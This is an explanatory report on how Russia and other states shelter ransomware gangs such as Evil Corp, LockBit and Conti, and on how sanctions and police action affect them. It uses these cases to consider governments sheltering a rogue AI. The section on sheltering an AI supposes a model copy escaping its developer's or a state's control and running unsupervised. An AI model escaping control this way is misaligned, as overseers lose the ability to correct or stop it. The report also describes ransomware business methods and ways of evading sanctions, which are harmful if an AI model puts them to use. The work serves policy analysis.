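# State protection of hackers as a model for governments sheltering rogue AI

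## How governments shelter hackers, and what sheltering an AI would mean

Some governments let criminal hackers work from their territory and decline to hand them over to foreign police. Russia is the best-known example. Russian-speaking gangs have disrupted hospitals, a fuel pipeline and local councils abroad, and for years the Russian authorities mostly left them alone. North Korea goes further and employs its hackers. If investigators traced a runaway copy of an AI model to servers in some country, and the government there declined to switch it off, how would we expect that government to act, based on how states have treated hackers?

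The comparison rests on one shared feature, that the harm falls largely on foreigners while the power to stop it belongs to the host state. The host state is the one where the hackers, or the computers running the AI, are located.

### The ransomware business

Most evidence about protected hackers concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes how several separate businesses usually contribute to a single attack.

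A ransomware attack starts with access to a company's network. Brokers get this access by buying stolen passwords in bulk or scanning the internet for machines with known flaws. They check that it works, look the company up in business registers to judge what it could pay, and sell the access for thousands of dollars. The buyer is often an affiliate, a hacker who rents ransomware from a gang and shares the ransom with the gang. The gang's developers write the software and run a web portal where the affiliate generates a new build with unique encryption keys, negotiates with the victim, and can publish the stolen files if the victim refuses to pay.

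LockBit, for a time one of the largest gangs, worked this way. According to the US Justice Department, its developer Dmitry Khoroshev recruited the affiliates, maintained the portal and the leak site, and typically took 20% of each ransom. Qilin, a leading gang of 2025, lets affiliates keep 80 to 85%, one of the highest shares on the market, according to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026). According to the NCSC paper, the developers' usual cut was about 45% until shortly before 2023. That is more than twice LockBit's, so the split probably varied a good deal between gangs. Some gangs employed hackers instead of renting out their software. Conti, for example, paid most of its hackers a salary plus commission and kept the bulk of the profit.

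Renting also means the developers may not know whom their customers are attacking. When an affiliate attacked Britain's Royal Mail, LockBit denied responsibility until it worked out which affiliate had done it. A government that wants to restrain a gang may therefore be dealing with a core group that has limited control over the people using its product.

Developers and affiliates depend on businesses called enablers. Some enablers provide bulletproof hosting, which means they rent out servers and ignore complaints and police requests. Europol describes hosts that sublet servers several times across different countries, so that a police request reaches a middleman and the evidence arrives late or incomplete. Other enablers launder money. Victims pay in cryptocurrency, and launderers move it rapidly between blockchains, or pool it with other people's coins, before changing it into ordinary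 money.

### Why the host state decides who faces arrest

Foreign police can do a lot of damage to this business without the host state's help. In May 2025, Europol coordinated an operation that took down around 300 servers and 650 internet domains. It also led to international arrest warrants for 20 people, but a warrant for someone in Russia achieves little unless Russian police act on it or the suspect travels.

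The LockBit case shows how location affects whether hackers are arrested. When American prosecutors indicted Khoroshev in May 2024, he was not in US custody and was last known to be in Russia, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Justice Department later said that seven key LockBit members had been charged and three arrested. One of the three, Rostislav Panev, a developer with Russian and Israeli citizenship, was arrested in Israel. Location also matters for money launderers. Investigators suspect a service named AudiA6 of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025, some of it for ransomware gangs. Police caught its two alleged administrators, a Ukrainian and a Russian, in Georgia in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Global crackdown exposes €336m crypto laundering linked to ransomware gangs*.

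Russian law does bar the government from extraditing its own citizens. Article 61 of the constitution provides that a citizen "may not be deported out of the Russian Federation or extradited to another state" (English text from the Supreme Court of the Russian Federation). When asked about the article in the House of Lords, a British minister replied that it was "not an unusual position to take" and that many EU countries had similar provisions (Hansard, 1995). The article does not prevent Russian prosecutors from trying a citizen in Russia.

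The bar also covers citizens only. Under the criminal codes as they stood in 2012, which a University of Nottingham database reproduces in CJAD's *Extradition*, Russia may extradite foreigners. The prosecutor general decides, and may refuse if, for instance, the suspect committed the act on Russian soil, as a foreign hacker working from Moscow would have done. The constitution explains why Russian hackers do not end up in American courts, but the reason so few have ended up in Russian ones lies in what the Russian state wants from them.

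Three Russian services come up repeatedly in the hacker cases. The Federal Security Service (FSB), a successor to the Soviet KGB, deals mainly with security at home. The Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) spies abroad, and the GRU is the military's intelligence arm. Members of the Conti gang discussed contacts with Russian intelligence in leaked messages. *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a report by the American cyber threat intelligence company Recorded Future, finds traces of all three services in the evidence on the gang.

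The FSB has recruited hackers since at least the 1990s, sometimes by arresting them and offering them paid work instead of prosecution. Requests from abroad could also help it find recruits. American and Russian police cooperated on online crime during the 2000s, until the Americans lost confidence in the arrangement. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant* (2021) quotes Milan Patel, a former technology chief of the FBI's cyber division, as saying, "We basically helped the FSB identify talent". Patel recalled telling Russian colleagues about suspects who then vanished and later turned up working for the Russian government.

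### Degrees of state involvement

"Shelter" covers several different relationships, and four terms separate them:

- **Inability:** the host state would stop the hackers if it could, but lacks the skill, the police or the information.
- **Tolerance:** the host state knows of the activity and leaves it alone.
- **Co-option:** the host state obtains services from criminals who otherwise work for themselves.
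- **State service:** the hackers are employees or soldiers of the state and work to its orders.

One operation can involve more than one of these. Dmitry Dokuchaev was a card fraudster in the early 2000s. The FSB reportedly recruited him under threat of prosecution, and he rose to the rank of major. American prosecutors charged him over the 2014 theft of Yahoo user data, and the FBI alleges that he and other officers protected, directed and paid criminal hackers, including Alexsey Belan. If the allegations are right, Dokuchaev was by then in state service and Belan was a co-opted criminal.

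Another scale, from Recorded Future, sorts cases by how visible the connection between the state and the criminals is. "Direct" links are precise ones between state institutions and criminals, with Dokuchaev as the example. "Indirect" links are cases where nobody can show a direct tie but there are clear signs that the state is using criminal resources, such as GameOver Zeus, a network of infected computers that Russia likely used for espionage or wartime attacks. "Tacit agreement" covers crime whose targets and timing happen to suit Russian interests while the Kremlin does nothing to stop it. A case's category depends as much on the available evidence as on the state's involvement, so a hacker secretly on the FSB payroll would be classed under tacit agreement if nobody had uncovered the employment.

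*Cyber Mercenaries* (Maurer, 2018) focuses on how states control the hackers who act for them. *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (Weber, 2018), a review of the book, describes its three categories. Under "delegation," the state has effective control of the hackers, as the United States has over contractors such as Raytheon. Under "orchestration," the state gives money and logistical help to a group that shares its ideology. One example is the Syrian Electronic Army, which gathered military intelligence for the Assad government and targeted the opposition. Under "sanctioning," the state makes the activity possible by ignoring it. Maurer finds that this is the usual pattern in the former Soviet Union, as long as the targets are abroad.

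The last term can be confusing because "to sanction" here means to permit. Imposing sanctions as a penalty on a named person or company is called designation.

Weber doubts that ideology separates the categories as cleanly as the book suggests, because American contractors must normally be citizens with security clearances and so share some allegiance too. States also move along the scale. In Maurer's account, China ignored its hackers until about 2003, then backed them for a decade, and has since tried to bring them under control.

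The third scale ranks governments by how much they are to blame for an attack. Attribution means establishing, and usually announcing, who was behind an attack, and analysts traditionally start by looking for the attacking machines. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) argues that this rarely works, and that for policymakers "who is to blame?" can matter more than "who did it?". He proposes holding nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out. Responsibility increases in steps, from governments that forbid attacks but cannot stop them, through those that ignore, encourage or support them, to those that conduct them. If the Russian authorities know about a gang and leave it alone, they would fall under "ignore".

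The scales line up only roughly:

| Degree | Healey: how much blame? | Maurer: how much control? | Recorded Future: how visible a link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Forbids attacks but cannot stop them | Not covered, since the state must knowingly enable the hackers | Not covered |
| Tolerance | Ignores | Sanctioning | Tacit, if the crime suits Russian interests |
| Co-option | Encourages or supports | Orchestration, roughly | Indirect or direct |
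| State service | Conducts | Delegation is the closest | Direct, once exposed |

Britain's National Crime Agency judged in 2023 that some of the best-known Russian gangs had links with the Russian state, but that in most instances these links very probably "extend only to tolerance of their activities". Recorded Future, looking at May 2024 to September 2025, argues that Russia has moved from passive tolerance to active management, with staged arrests and protection that depends on how useful a gang is. The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the British agency describes the typical case, while Recorded Future draws heavily on leaked chats among senior figures in a few large gangs, where one would expect ties to the state to be closest. Recorded Future also treats arrests and prisoner exchanges as indicators of Russian priorities, not proof of them.

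The company's earlier claim that Russia can shut these criminals down whenever it likes is more doubtful. The company inferred this from the reach of Russian surveillance, and no outsider has been able to test it across the whole criminal trade. Whether the claim is true matters because it determines whether Russia is tolerating these criminals or is unable to stop them.

### What would count as sheltering an AI

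A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with this file and enough compute (the specialized chips and data centers on which AI models run) can run the model. An unauthorized AI instance is a running copy that the model's developer did not permit and does not control, such as one that a criminal runs from stolen weights to write fraudulent emails. A rogue AI is an unauthorized AI instance that acts without a person directing it.

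A host state shelters a rogue AI if it knows that the AI is running on computers in its territory, could stop it, and chooses not to. If the government leaves the AI alone, that is tolerance. If it gets something in return, such as intelligence or research, that is co-option. If it cannot find the AI or lacks the technical means to remove it, that is inability, and threatening the government would make little sense when it might welcome help. Outsiders could find it hard to tell sheltering from inability, as they already do with hackers, and a government that was sheltering an AI would have good reason to claim that it could not stop it.

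Healey's approach is the easiest to apply to AI. Other governments could hold the host state responsible for what came from its data centers before anyone had settled whether the AI was acting alone or a person was directing it. The legal protection that Russian hackers have is the hardest to apply, because Article 61 protects citizens and an AI model isn't a citizen. The Russian procedure code even allows the authorities to hand over the instruments of a crime on request when they cannot extradite the suspect (CJAD reproduces the article). That provision clearly wasn't written with AI in mind, but a server is much closer to an instrument than to a citizen. A government that refused to act against a rogue AI would therefore have to defend the refusal as a policy choice.

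If a government steals a model's weights and runs the model in its own data centers under its own control, the model is an unauthorized AI instance but not a rogue one. The nearest hacker equivalent is state service. The government isn't sheltering anyone or keeping a bargain, and the theft raises the usual espionage questions of how the government got in and what it can do with the weights.

A government that found a rogue AI on its territory could copy the weights off the server and run a second instance for itself, much as the FSB turned suspects into staff. A developer that reported the runaway copy to the local authorities would be telling them where to find it. A state has to choose between leaving a hacker free to commit crimes and hiring them, or at least split the hacker's time between the two. Because weights can be copied, the state could run its own instance of an AI while the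 rogue one kept running. Conversely, a model the state had stolen might escape its control, and whether the state was then sheltering a rogue AI would depend on what it did once it found out.

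## Evil Corp and LockBit: sanctions and exposure against protected gangs

When a host state will not arrest a gang, foreign governments can still try to cut off its income and publish its members' names. They have done both to two Russian-speaking gangs: Evil Corp, which had unusually close ties to Russian intelligence, and LockBit, which was the world's biggest ransomware business until early 2024. Both gangs weakened afterwards, although Russia arrested neither leader.

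### A family firm in Moscow

The fullest public account of Evil Corp is a 2024 paper of the same name from Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and the Australian Federal Police. Most cybercrime groups exist mainly online, but Evil Corp was a family business with premises in Moscow, including two cafés. Its founder, Maksim Yakubets, brought in his father, who had a history in money laundering, along with a brother and two cousins. Members and their partners went on holiday together.

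The gang ran networks of money mules (people who pass stolen money through their own accounts), traded cryptocurrency, set up front companies and employed lawyers. According to the NCA, this skill at turning stolen access into spendable money was arguably more important to the gang's success than its technical ability.

Evil Corp began in 2014 with Dridex, malware that stole online banking logins. From mid-2017 it also used Dridex infections to install its own ransomware, BitPaymer, mostly at large or well-known organizations. According to the NCA, the group extorted at least $300 million from victims worldwide over more than a decade.

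Before 2019, Russian intelligence services gave the gang tasks, including cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. Yakubets handled these contacts and built, or tried to build, relationships with officials in the FSB, the SVR and the GRU. In December 2019, the American government said he also worked for the FSB (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Sanctions Russian Cybercrime Outfit 'Evil Corp'*, 2019). All this is co-option, and for Yakubets it may have come close to state service. But the *Evil Corp* paper describes none of the operations, so outsiders cannot judge how much Russia gained from them.

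Yakubets also had connections through his father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former high-ranking officer in Vympel, a secretive FSB unit. Benderskiy used his contacts to help the gang develop its relationships with intelligence officials. In December 2019, the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp and several of its members, American prosecutors announced indictments, and the State Department offered $5 million for Yakubets. Benderskiy then provided senior members with security and made sure that the Russian authorities did not pursue them. Members seem to have been fairly free to appear in public. Three years after the sanctions, Igor Turashev, a senior member for whom the US had offered a reward, entered his company in a hackathon organized by the Wagner mercenary group and took third place.

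Western officials consider the case exceptional, according to The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy*. Benderskiy does not appear to hold a formal post in the security services, so some of what looks like state policy may have been a favor from a powerful relative, though the gang was safe from arrest either way.

### How a designation reaches a gang with nothing abroad

A designation freezes whatever the named person owns within the sanctioning country's reach, which may be nothing if a hacker keeps everything in Russia. But a ransomware gang depends on payments from foreigners, and a designation also bars those under the sanctioning country's jurisdiction from paying.

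The US rules come from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), whose *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) sets out the risks for victims. Americans may not deal with a designated person "directly or indirectly", which rules out paying through a middleman. Liability is strict, so OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that didn't know whom it was paying. A victim can apply for a license to pay, but OFAC refuses by default. Its main concession is that it is more likely to settle the matter with a private letter than a public fine if the victim reports the attack quickly and cooperates with the police. In Britain, paying a designated person is a criminal offense that can lead to prison, according to *Financial sanctions guidance for ransomware* from OFAC's British counterpart, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation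 (OFSI).

Victims rarely handle a ransom alone. They may have an insurer, lawyers, a negotiator and a firm that obtains the cryptocurrency, and OFAC warns these helpers that they risk penalties too. The helpers have good reason to be careful, because they handle many ransoms and a penalty could threaten their whole business. So even a victim desperate to pay may find nobody willing to send the money.

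Somebody then has to work out who is behind the attack. MacColl, Mott and Saiz Erausquin, in *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*, report on a February 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a British think tank, where 35 experts from Britain, the United States and Canada discussed this process. The firm that arranges the payment usually does the check, comparing the attackers' cryptocurrency wallets, internet addresses, chat accounts, code and phrasing with those of people under sanctions. The results are often inconclusive, and participants said the final call felt like "rolling the dice".

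Britain sanctions individual criminals and avoids banning payments to a whole ransomware brand, partly because a ban would leave some victims with no way to recover their data. But if a sanctioned leader takes a cut of every ransom, the whole gang can become what MacColl and colleagues call "unpayable", because any payment to it may reach a sanctioned person.

A designated gang therefore has to hide who it is. This hurts its business because victims are more willing to pay a gang with a record of handing over working decryption keys, and a gang that changes its name loses that record. This pressure works only on someone who needs money from people within reach of the sanctions. It would have little effect on a hacker with a government salary or an AI that didn't need ransoms.

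### Evil Corp's changes of name

After December 2019, Evil Corp switched from Dridex to another tool, SocGholish, for breaking into networks. Members closed online accounts and restricted their movements. In mid-2020 the gang introduced new ransomware, WastedLocker, but investigators soon connected it to Evil Corp.

OFAC published the first version of its advisory in October 2020. *To HADES and Back*, a 2022 analysis by the American security company Mandiant, reports that WastedLocker attacks then stopped and several closely related kinds of ransomware appeared in quick succession. Evil Corp had already been under sanctions for ten months. The advisory added no new prohibition, but it spelled out the danger to anyone who paid. If the advisory caused the change, the gang was responding to its victims' fear of penalties, since its own legal position was the same as before. Mandiant also read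 the rapid changes as a sign that the gang was having trouble getting paid.

The NCA lists Hades, Phoenix Locker, PayloadBIN and Macaw among the new names. All four shared much of their code, which is part of what people examine in a sanctions check, so renaming the ransomware could help only until somebody compared the new version with the old one.

Using another gang's ransomware hid Evil Corp's involvement better. By 2022 a group with strong links to Evil Corp had moved from Hades to LockBit, and Mandiant judged that it probably did so to evade sanctions. The NCA later identified Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, Yakubets's second-in-command, as a LockBit affiliate who had taken part in attacks on many organizations. Many affiliates used LockBit's software, so a victim who saw its name on a ransom note had little reason to suspect Evil Corp.

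In exchange for this cover, Ryzhenkov had to give LockBit a share of each ransom. Evil Corp had once rented out its own network of Dridex-infected computers to other criminals, but its second-in-command was now a customer of another gang.

### How far Evil Corp declined

The NCA concludes that Evil Corp's success and influence have dwindled since late 2019. But in 2020 or 2021, while the gang was under American sanctions, a single victim of a Phoenix Locker attack paid $40 million, the largest ransom payment on record at the time. That is more than the gang took in an average year, which was about $30 million if the $300 million is spread evenly over ten years.

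The payment is consistent with the finding, because a gang in decline can still collect one very large ransom, and large gangs' incomes are probably uneven. But it also shows that hiding behind a new name could work, at least once. Figures for the gang's income before and after 2019 would show whether it declined, but the NCA has published only the total.

The NCA's assessment also warrants caution because the agency supported the 2019 operation and is partly judging its own work. Turashev had begun to fall out with Yakubets in mid-2019, months before the sanctions, and went on to lead the development of a separate ransomware, DoppelPaymer. According to the *Evil Corp* paper, the December action worsened the quarrel and bred mistrust in the group, but the gang might have shrunk somewhat even without sanctions.

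One participant in the 2025 workshop argued that Evil Corp's key members never regained their influence. MacColl and colleagues report that it is unclear whether becoming affiliates cost them much money. There is therefore better evidence that Evil Corp lost its standing and independence than that it lost most of its income.

The sanctions also did not persuade Russia to hand anyone over. The NCA dates the gang's intelligence tasks to before 2019, but that doesn't show that the sanctions ended them, since later tasks may have stayed secret. In October 2024 the three governments announced new sanctions. The United States designated seven people and two entities, Britain 15 people and Australia three. Those named included the gang's protector, Benderskiy, as well as hackers. American prosecutors also unsealed an indictment of Ryzhenkov for attacks with BitPaymer, The Record reported.

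### LockBit and Operation Cronos

LockBit, where Ryzhenkov hid, was a much bigger business than Evil Corp. It accounted for 20 to 30% of the victims listed on ransomware gangs' leak sites, according to *The State of Ransomware* (2026), a quarterly report from the Israeli security company Check Point Research. American prosecutors say LockBit attacked more than 2,500 victims and extracted at least $500 million, according to VPNCentral's *Ransomware Market Consolidates Around Qilin, LockBit 5.0, The Gentlemen, and Hyflock*.

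In February 2024, Operation Cronos, an international police operation led by the NCA, took control of LockBit's systems. Affiliates had run their attacks through LockBit's portal, so the police gained evidence about them as well as the developers. The NCA released information from the seized systems in stages, including one batch in October 2024, on the same day that it named Ryzhenkov as an affiliate. Hiding among LockBit's affiliates may have protected him from sanctions checks, but it also made his cover depend on how well LockBit guarded its records.

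In May 2024, when American prosecutors indicted Khoroshev, the authorities also sanctioned him. LockBit affiliates now had two reasons to leave. The police might know who they were, and any victim who paid them risked paying a sanctioned person, because Khoroshev usually took 20% of the ransom. That payment risk would come up in every negotiation, even for an affiliate with no connection to Evil Corp or any other sanctioned group.

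MacColl and colleagues cite figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, showing that payments to LockBit fell 79% in the second half of 2024. The takeover and the sanctions on Khoroshev came three months apart, so no one can tell how much each contributed to the fall. Affiliates who feared arrest would have left even if Khoroshev had never been sanctioned.

Many of them kept working in ransomware. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* recounts that a gang called RansomHub filled the gap and became the leading ransomware service, until it abruptly shut down in April 2025. Qilin grew after that. The founder of The Gentlemen, one of the two largest gangs by late 2026, had earlier been an affiliate of several gangs, including LockBit.

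### LockBit's return

LockBit announced version 4.0 of its ransomware in December 2024 and offered it to affiliates two months later. The American incident-response firm Arete saw no cases involving it in 2025 (*LockBit 5.0 Ransomware Threat Resurgence*). In May 2025 an unknown person broke into one of the gang's servers and published its database. The leak included nearly 60,000 Bitcoin addresses and records of the ransomware that affiliates had built, some of which named intended victims (Arete, *LockBit Ransomware Leak 2025 Exposes Internal Data*). It gave affiliates who had stayed after Operation Cronos a second reason to doubt that LockBit could keep their information secret.

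In September 2025 LockBit launched version 5.0 on a criminal forum and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500 in Bitcoin. Check Point Research counted 79 victims on the gang's leak site in the last quarter of 2025 and 163 in the first quarter of 2026, when LockBit ranked fourth among all gangs. Of those 163 victims, 85 appeared in January, 33 in February and 45 in March. The January count was probably higher because the gang had been collecting access to networks before the launch.

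LockBit's recovery did not last. Pogorelec (2026), using Check Point's figures, reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* that the gang listed fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026 and fell out of the top ten in the third. Researchers think affiliates who left in 2024 may have formed new partnerships and declined to return. LockBit still operates, and the tracker RansomLook, in *Lockbit5*, showed 18 new posts on the gang's site over 30 days in August 2026.

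| Period | LockBit's listed victims | All gangs' listed victims | LockBit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2024 | Varied | Varied | 20–30% |
| October–December 2025 | 79 | 2,416 | About 3% |
| January–March 2026 | 163 | 2,122 | About 8% |
| July–September 2026 | Outside the top ten | 2,830 | Below about 3% |

The last share is an estimate. The top ten gangs had 49% of that quarter's victims, and Qilin and The Gentlemen together had about 25%, so the other eight averaged about 3% each. LockBit ranked below all ten.

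Leak-site counts are a rough measure because victims who pay quickly may never appear, and a gang that wants to look busy can recycle old cases or invent new ones. Check Point raises the possibility that LockBit padded its early 2026 figures in this way, which would make its comeback even smaller than those figures suggest.

The gang's victims also changed. Americans used to make up more than half of those it listed, but only 21% in the first quarter of 2026, with more in Italy, Brazil and Turkey. Check Point Research leaves open whether LockBit is avoiding the countries that pursue it hardest or its new affiliates come from different places. Victims in Brazil or Turkey also have less reason to worry about American penalties for paying, though nobody has shown that the gang chose them for that reason. If LockBit did change targets deliberately, the pressure protected the countries that applied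 it partly by moving attacks to others.

### Exposure as the main use of sanctions

About a year after Britain first designated ransomware criminals in February 2023, its cyber sanctions list contained 29 people and five entities. A journalist filed a freedom of information request to find out how many victims had paid someone on the list. Britain's sanctions office, OFSI, said it "has received no reports of breaches" involving such payments, according to The Record's *British authorities have never detected a breach of ransomware sanctions*.

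Some British victims had probably paid a designated person without anyone noticing. One participant in the 2025 workshop had refused to arrange a payment because of the sanctions risk, but the client found another firm that did. The participant believed that part of that ransom reached a designated person. Another said that victims could "shop around for lower standards". MacColl and colleagues write that, despite publicly known allegations, no one had by then received a fine or public reprimand for breaching ransomware sanctions. Sanctions checks do slow payments down, and participants said that victims and the firms that help them feared penalties, though that fear may fade if no penalties ever come.

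The NCA replied that payments are only part of the point. Will Lyne, its head of cyber intelligence, said the agency believed sanctions had made it harder for criminals to profit and had also "contributed to sowing discord within certain groups". Other officials described exposure as the more valuable effect. Once a hacker is publicly named, colleagues and the corrupt Russian officials who expect bribes or hand out tasks may start to see that person as a risk.

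The authorities can also benefit from leaving names off the list. A suspect who is not named may feel safe enough to travel to a country where police can arrest them. Leaving out someone who is secretly cooperating spares that person trouble, and hackers who are named may resent partners who were left off.

Exposure through sanctions is especially important in Britain because prosecutors there will not charge a foreign hacker unless they have a reasonable chance of bringing the case to court. Sanctions are therefore the British authorities' best way to name one. American prosecutors have been much more willing to indict people they may never catch.

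The claims about discord among the criminals come largely from the agencies that impose the sanctions, and outsiders can rarely check them. The evidence from LockBit is somewhat better because the affiliates' absence shows up in the victim counts. But the police had also seized LockBit's systems and published material from them, which sanctions alone would not achieve.

Exposure can also tie a hacker more closely to the host state. A named hacker may hesitate to travel abroad and needs more protection at home. After the 2019 indictments, Evil Corp's senior members relied on Benderskiy for their security. That probably gave him, and through him the Russian services, more leverage over them.

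### Payment totals for ransomware as a whole

If sanctions reduced payments across the trade, the effect might show up in national totals. The best official series comes from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other financial businesses. The figures in FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) go by the date of the attack:

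| Year | Reported incidents | Reported payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,206 | About $620 million |
| 2023 | 1,512 | About $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | 1,476 | About $734 million |

The 2022 amount is calculated from FinCEN's statement that payments rose 77% in 2023. An earlier FinCEN figure of nearly $1.2 billion for 2021, summarized by the law firm Orrick (2022), was based on the date banks filed their reports, so it does not belong in the same series.

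Designations alone did not bring the total down. Reported payments reached a record in 2021, two years after the action against Evil Corp, and a new one in 2023, when Britain and the United States designated seven people connected with the Conti and Trickbot gangs, including Trickbot's Vitaly Kovalev. These figures cannot show whether the total would have risen further without those measures.

The drop of about a third in 2024 came after police operations against the two gangs that had earned the most. American police disrupted ALPHV, also called BlackCat, in December 2023, and Operation Cronos targeted LockBit two months later. Over the three years, FinCEN links $395 million to ALPHV and $252 million to LockBit. Khoroshev was sanctioned in the middle of 2024, so the effect of his designation can't be separated from that of the police operations in annual totals.

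Reported incidents fell by only 2% in 2024, so nearly all of the drop in total payments came from smaller sums per incident. The median payment fell by 11%, much less than the total, which suggests that the biggest ransoms became rarer or smaller. The troubles of the two highest-earning gangs that year could explain this, as could better backups at large companies.

FinCEN counts only the payments that financial businesses notice and report, and it includes attempted payments as well as completed ones. Payments that victims hide for fear of a penalty would be missing, so stricter sanctions could lower the reported total without reducing what the gangs receive.

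Victims have enough other reasons to refuse payment that a company could do so without considering sanctions. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the incidents the American response firm handled in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. Many attackers now steal data without locking anything, so all they can sell is a promise to delete it. Victims cannot verify that promise, and paying rarely frees them from the duty to notify customers and regulators. Leaked chats from one gang, Silent Ransom Group, identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

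Meanwhile the number of victims has kept rising. Gangs listed 977 on their leak sites in the first quarter of 2024, when the police took over LockBit, and 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record. Some of the increase may come from more victims refusing to pay, since those who refuse are the most likely to be listed. But the attacks are also spread across more gangs. Pogorelec reports 117 active brands in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second, and for the first time gangs outside the top ten had most of the victims.

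Some workshop participants thought that sanctions had helped to break up the big gangs, and worried that this might leave victims worse off. Small or short-lived gangs have less of a reputation to protect. One such gang, Obscura, used ransomware with a bug that permanently destroyed any file larger than a gigabyte, whether or not the victim paid. Hackers working alone without a brand, known in the industry as lone wolves, accounted for 6% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, tied for first with The Gentlemen. Lone wolves have no gang name to hide, and they give whoever runs the sanctions check very little to compare.

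## Conti and Trickbot: the terms of protection in leaked messages

Conti's dealings with Russian intelligence are easier to study than Evil Corp's because somebody leaked Conti's own messages. Most of what the public knows about Evil Corp's dealings comes from Western police. Conti grew out of Trickbot, a gang that began by stealing bank logins, and the two shared staff and a leader known as Stern. In 2021 Conti took at least $180 million from its victims, according to a Chainalysis estimate in The Intercept (2022). That May it attacked Ireland's public health service, which refused to pay the $20 million ransom and faced a recovery bill of about €100 million.

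### How the messages became public

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and Conti announced its support for the Russian government the next day. On February 27 a Twitter account, ContiLeaks, began publishing the gang's internal chats, which came to more than 60,000 messages, and it later published the gang's source code. Accounts differ on how the files got out. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) says that a Ukrainian member gave them to a Ukrainian security researcher, who put them online. According to The Record's *Inside Conti leaks*, somebody hacked the gang's chat server.

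A second account, Trickleaks, appeared on March 4 and promised "evidence of the FSB's cooperation" with Trickbot members, according to Cyjax's *Who is Trickbot* (2022). The account released chats from June 2020 to November 2021, along with dossiers on individual members. A later leak exposed the chats of Black Basta, a ransomware gang connected to former Conti members. Those chats included messages from 2023 and 2024.

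The Conti and Trickbot messages are almost certainly genuine. In *Conti Leaks*, the security company Trellix reports that many of the servers mentioned in the chats matched those it had already linked to Trickbot, and that a good portion were still running.

But genuine messages can contain false claims. The writers were mostly gang members talking to each other, so what they wrote about officials is usually secondhand, and some of it is gossip about their boss. Only some of the chat rooms leaked, and Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture* (2022) warns that some messages are missing or encrypted and that the slang is easy to mistranslate.

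### What the gang did for the intelligence services

The strongest evidence of work for the state concerns Academi, the American military contractor formerly called Blackwater. The gang broke into its network in July 2020, and Stern told his staff to look for chats, contracts, emails, personal data and accounts. Trellix concludes from the messages that the request came from one of two "offices" for which the gang sometimes did volunteer work. It thinks one of these offices was probably the FSB's St. Petersburg branch, because a manager mentioned the branch's address in another chat.

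The gang may also have wanted a ransom. It was working with Maze, another ransomware operation, which negotiated over one of the affected networks. Recorded Future considers it unclear whether a Russian agency ordered the break-in, but thinks the government received files from it.

The Bellingcat case is better known and harder to interpret. Bellingcat is an investigative journalism group that helped identify the FSB officers suspected of poisoning the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In April 2021 a Conti manager, Mango, asked a senior member, Professor, whether they were really interested in "such data", adding, "are we patriots or what?" Professor replied that of course they were. Mango then pasted in a chat with a hacker who had a working password for a Bellingcat journalist's email. The hacker wrote that he was downloading files, and then wrote "NAVALNI FSB".

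John Fokker of Trellix told The Record that the hackers were saving material in a folder with that name. He took this as a sign of some relationship with the FSB, but added that nobody knew whether a state had guided them. Rapid7 (2022), another security company, saw signs that the FSB was involved in part of the gang's funding. The messages translated by The Intercept do not mention this. Alternatively, the hacker may just have been giving the name of a file he had found, since Bellingcat had been investigating the FSB's role in the poisoning.

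A separate tip makes an FSB request more likely. The day after the leak began, Christo Grozev of Bellingcat wrote that an anonymous person had warned his organization in 2021 about a crime group "acting on an FSB order". The group had reportedly hacked a contributor and wanted only material on Navalny. Nershi and Grossman write that the gang later gave stolen documents to the FSB, but the exchange that The Intercept translated ends before any handover.

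The only source here on two other services, the GRU and the SVR, is Recorded Future's reading of the chats, which the company calls anecdotal. Professor provided a list for the GRU to review. Some researchers speculate that it contained the gang's past victims, so that the GRU could choose targets among them. Professor also knew that his "paying" contacts in the SVR wanted intelligence on COVID-19. Recorded Future takes this to mean either that he was an SVR informant or that he bribed its officers to avoid arrest. If he was an informant, the COVID-19 intelligence was a service to the state, but if he was buying protection with bribes, it's unclear whether he supplied any.

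### What the gang received

The most specific benefit in the chats is a warning Stern received from someone inside the government. According to Nershi and Grossman, the source told him that Russian police had reopened a case against the gang at the request of the United States, assured him that they would not investigate seriously, and advised him to lie low for at least ten days.

Other members had some idea of which agencies they could rely on. In October 2021 two alleged Trickbot members appeared in an American court, and soon afterwards colleagues were locked out of some of the gang's cryptocurrency wallets. Nisos' *Trickbot in Light of Trickleaks Data* (2023) reports that one of these colleagues, Brooks, worried that the arrests had exposed the group. Silver, who was apparently senior, reassured him that the interior ministry, which runs the ordinary police, would expect a payoff, while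 the FSB and the SVR were on their side or neutral. Silver's reply shows that one member expected a demand for a bribe, but it doesn't establish that anyone paid one. Recorded Future does think that Russian cybercriminals in general most likely pay the security services for protection.

Members believed that Stern was their main connection to the state. Angelo, a tester and coder, called him the link to someone like a department head at the FSB. A colleague wondered whether Stern was an operative under the agency's control. In another chat, Angelo credited Stern with saving them from the fate of REvil, a rival gang whose members Russia arrested in January 2022. Much of the testimony about Stern comes from this one employee, who may never have met an FSB officer. Nisos looked for a direct link between Trickbot members and the government and found none, though it found that members probably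 believed there was one.

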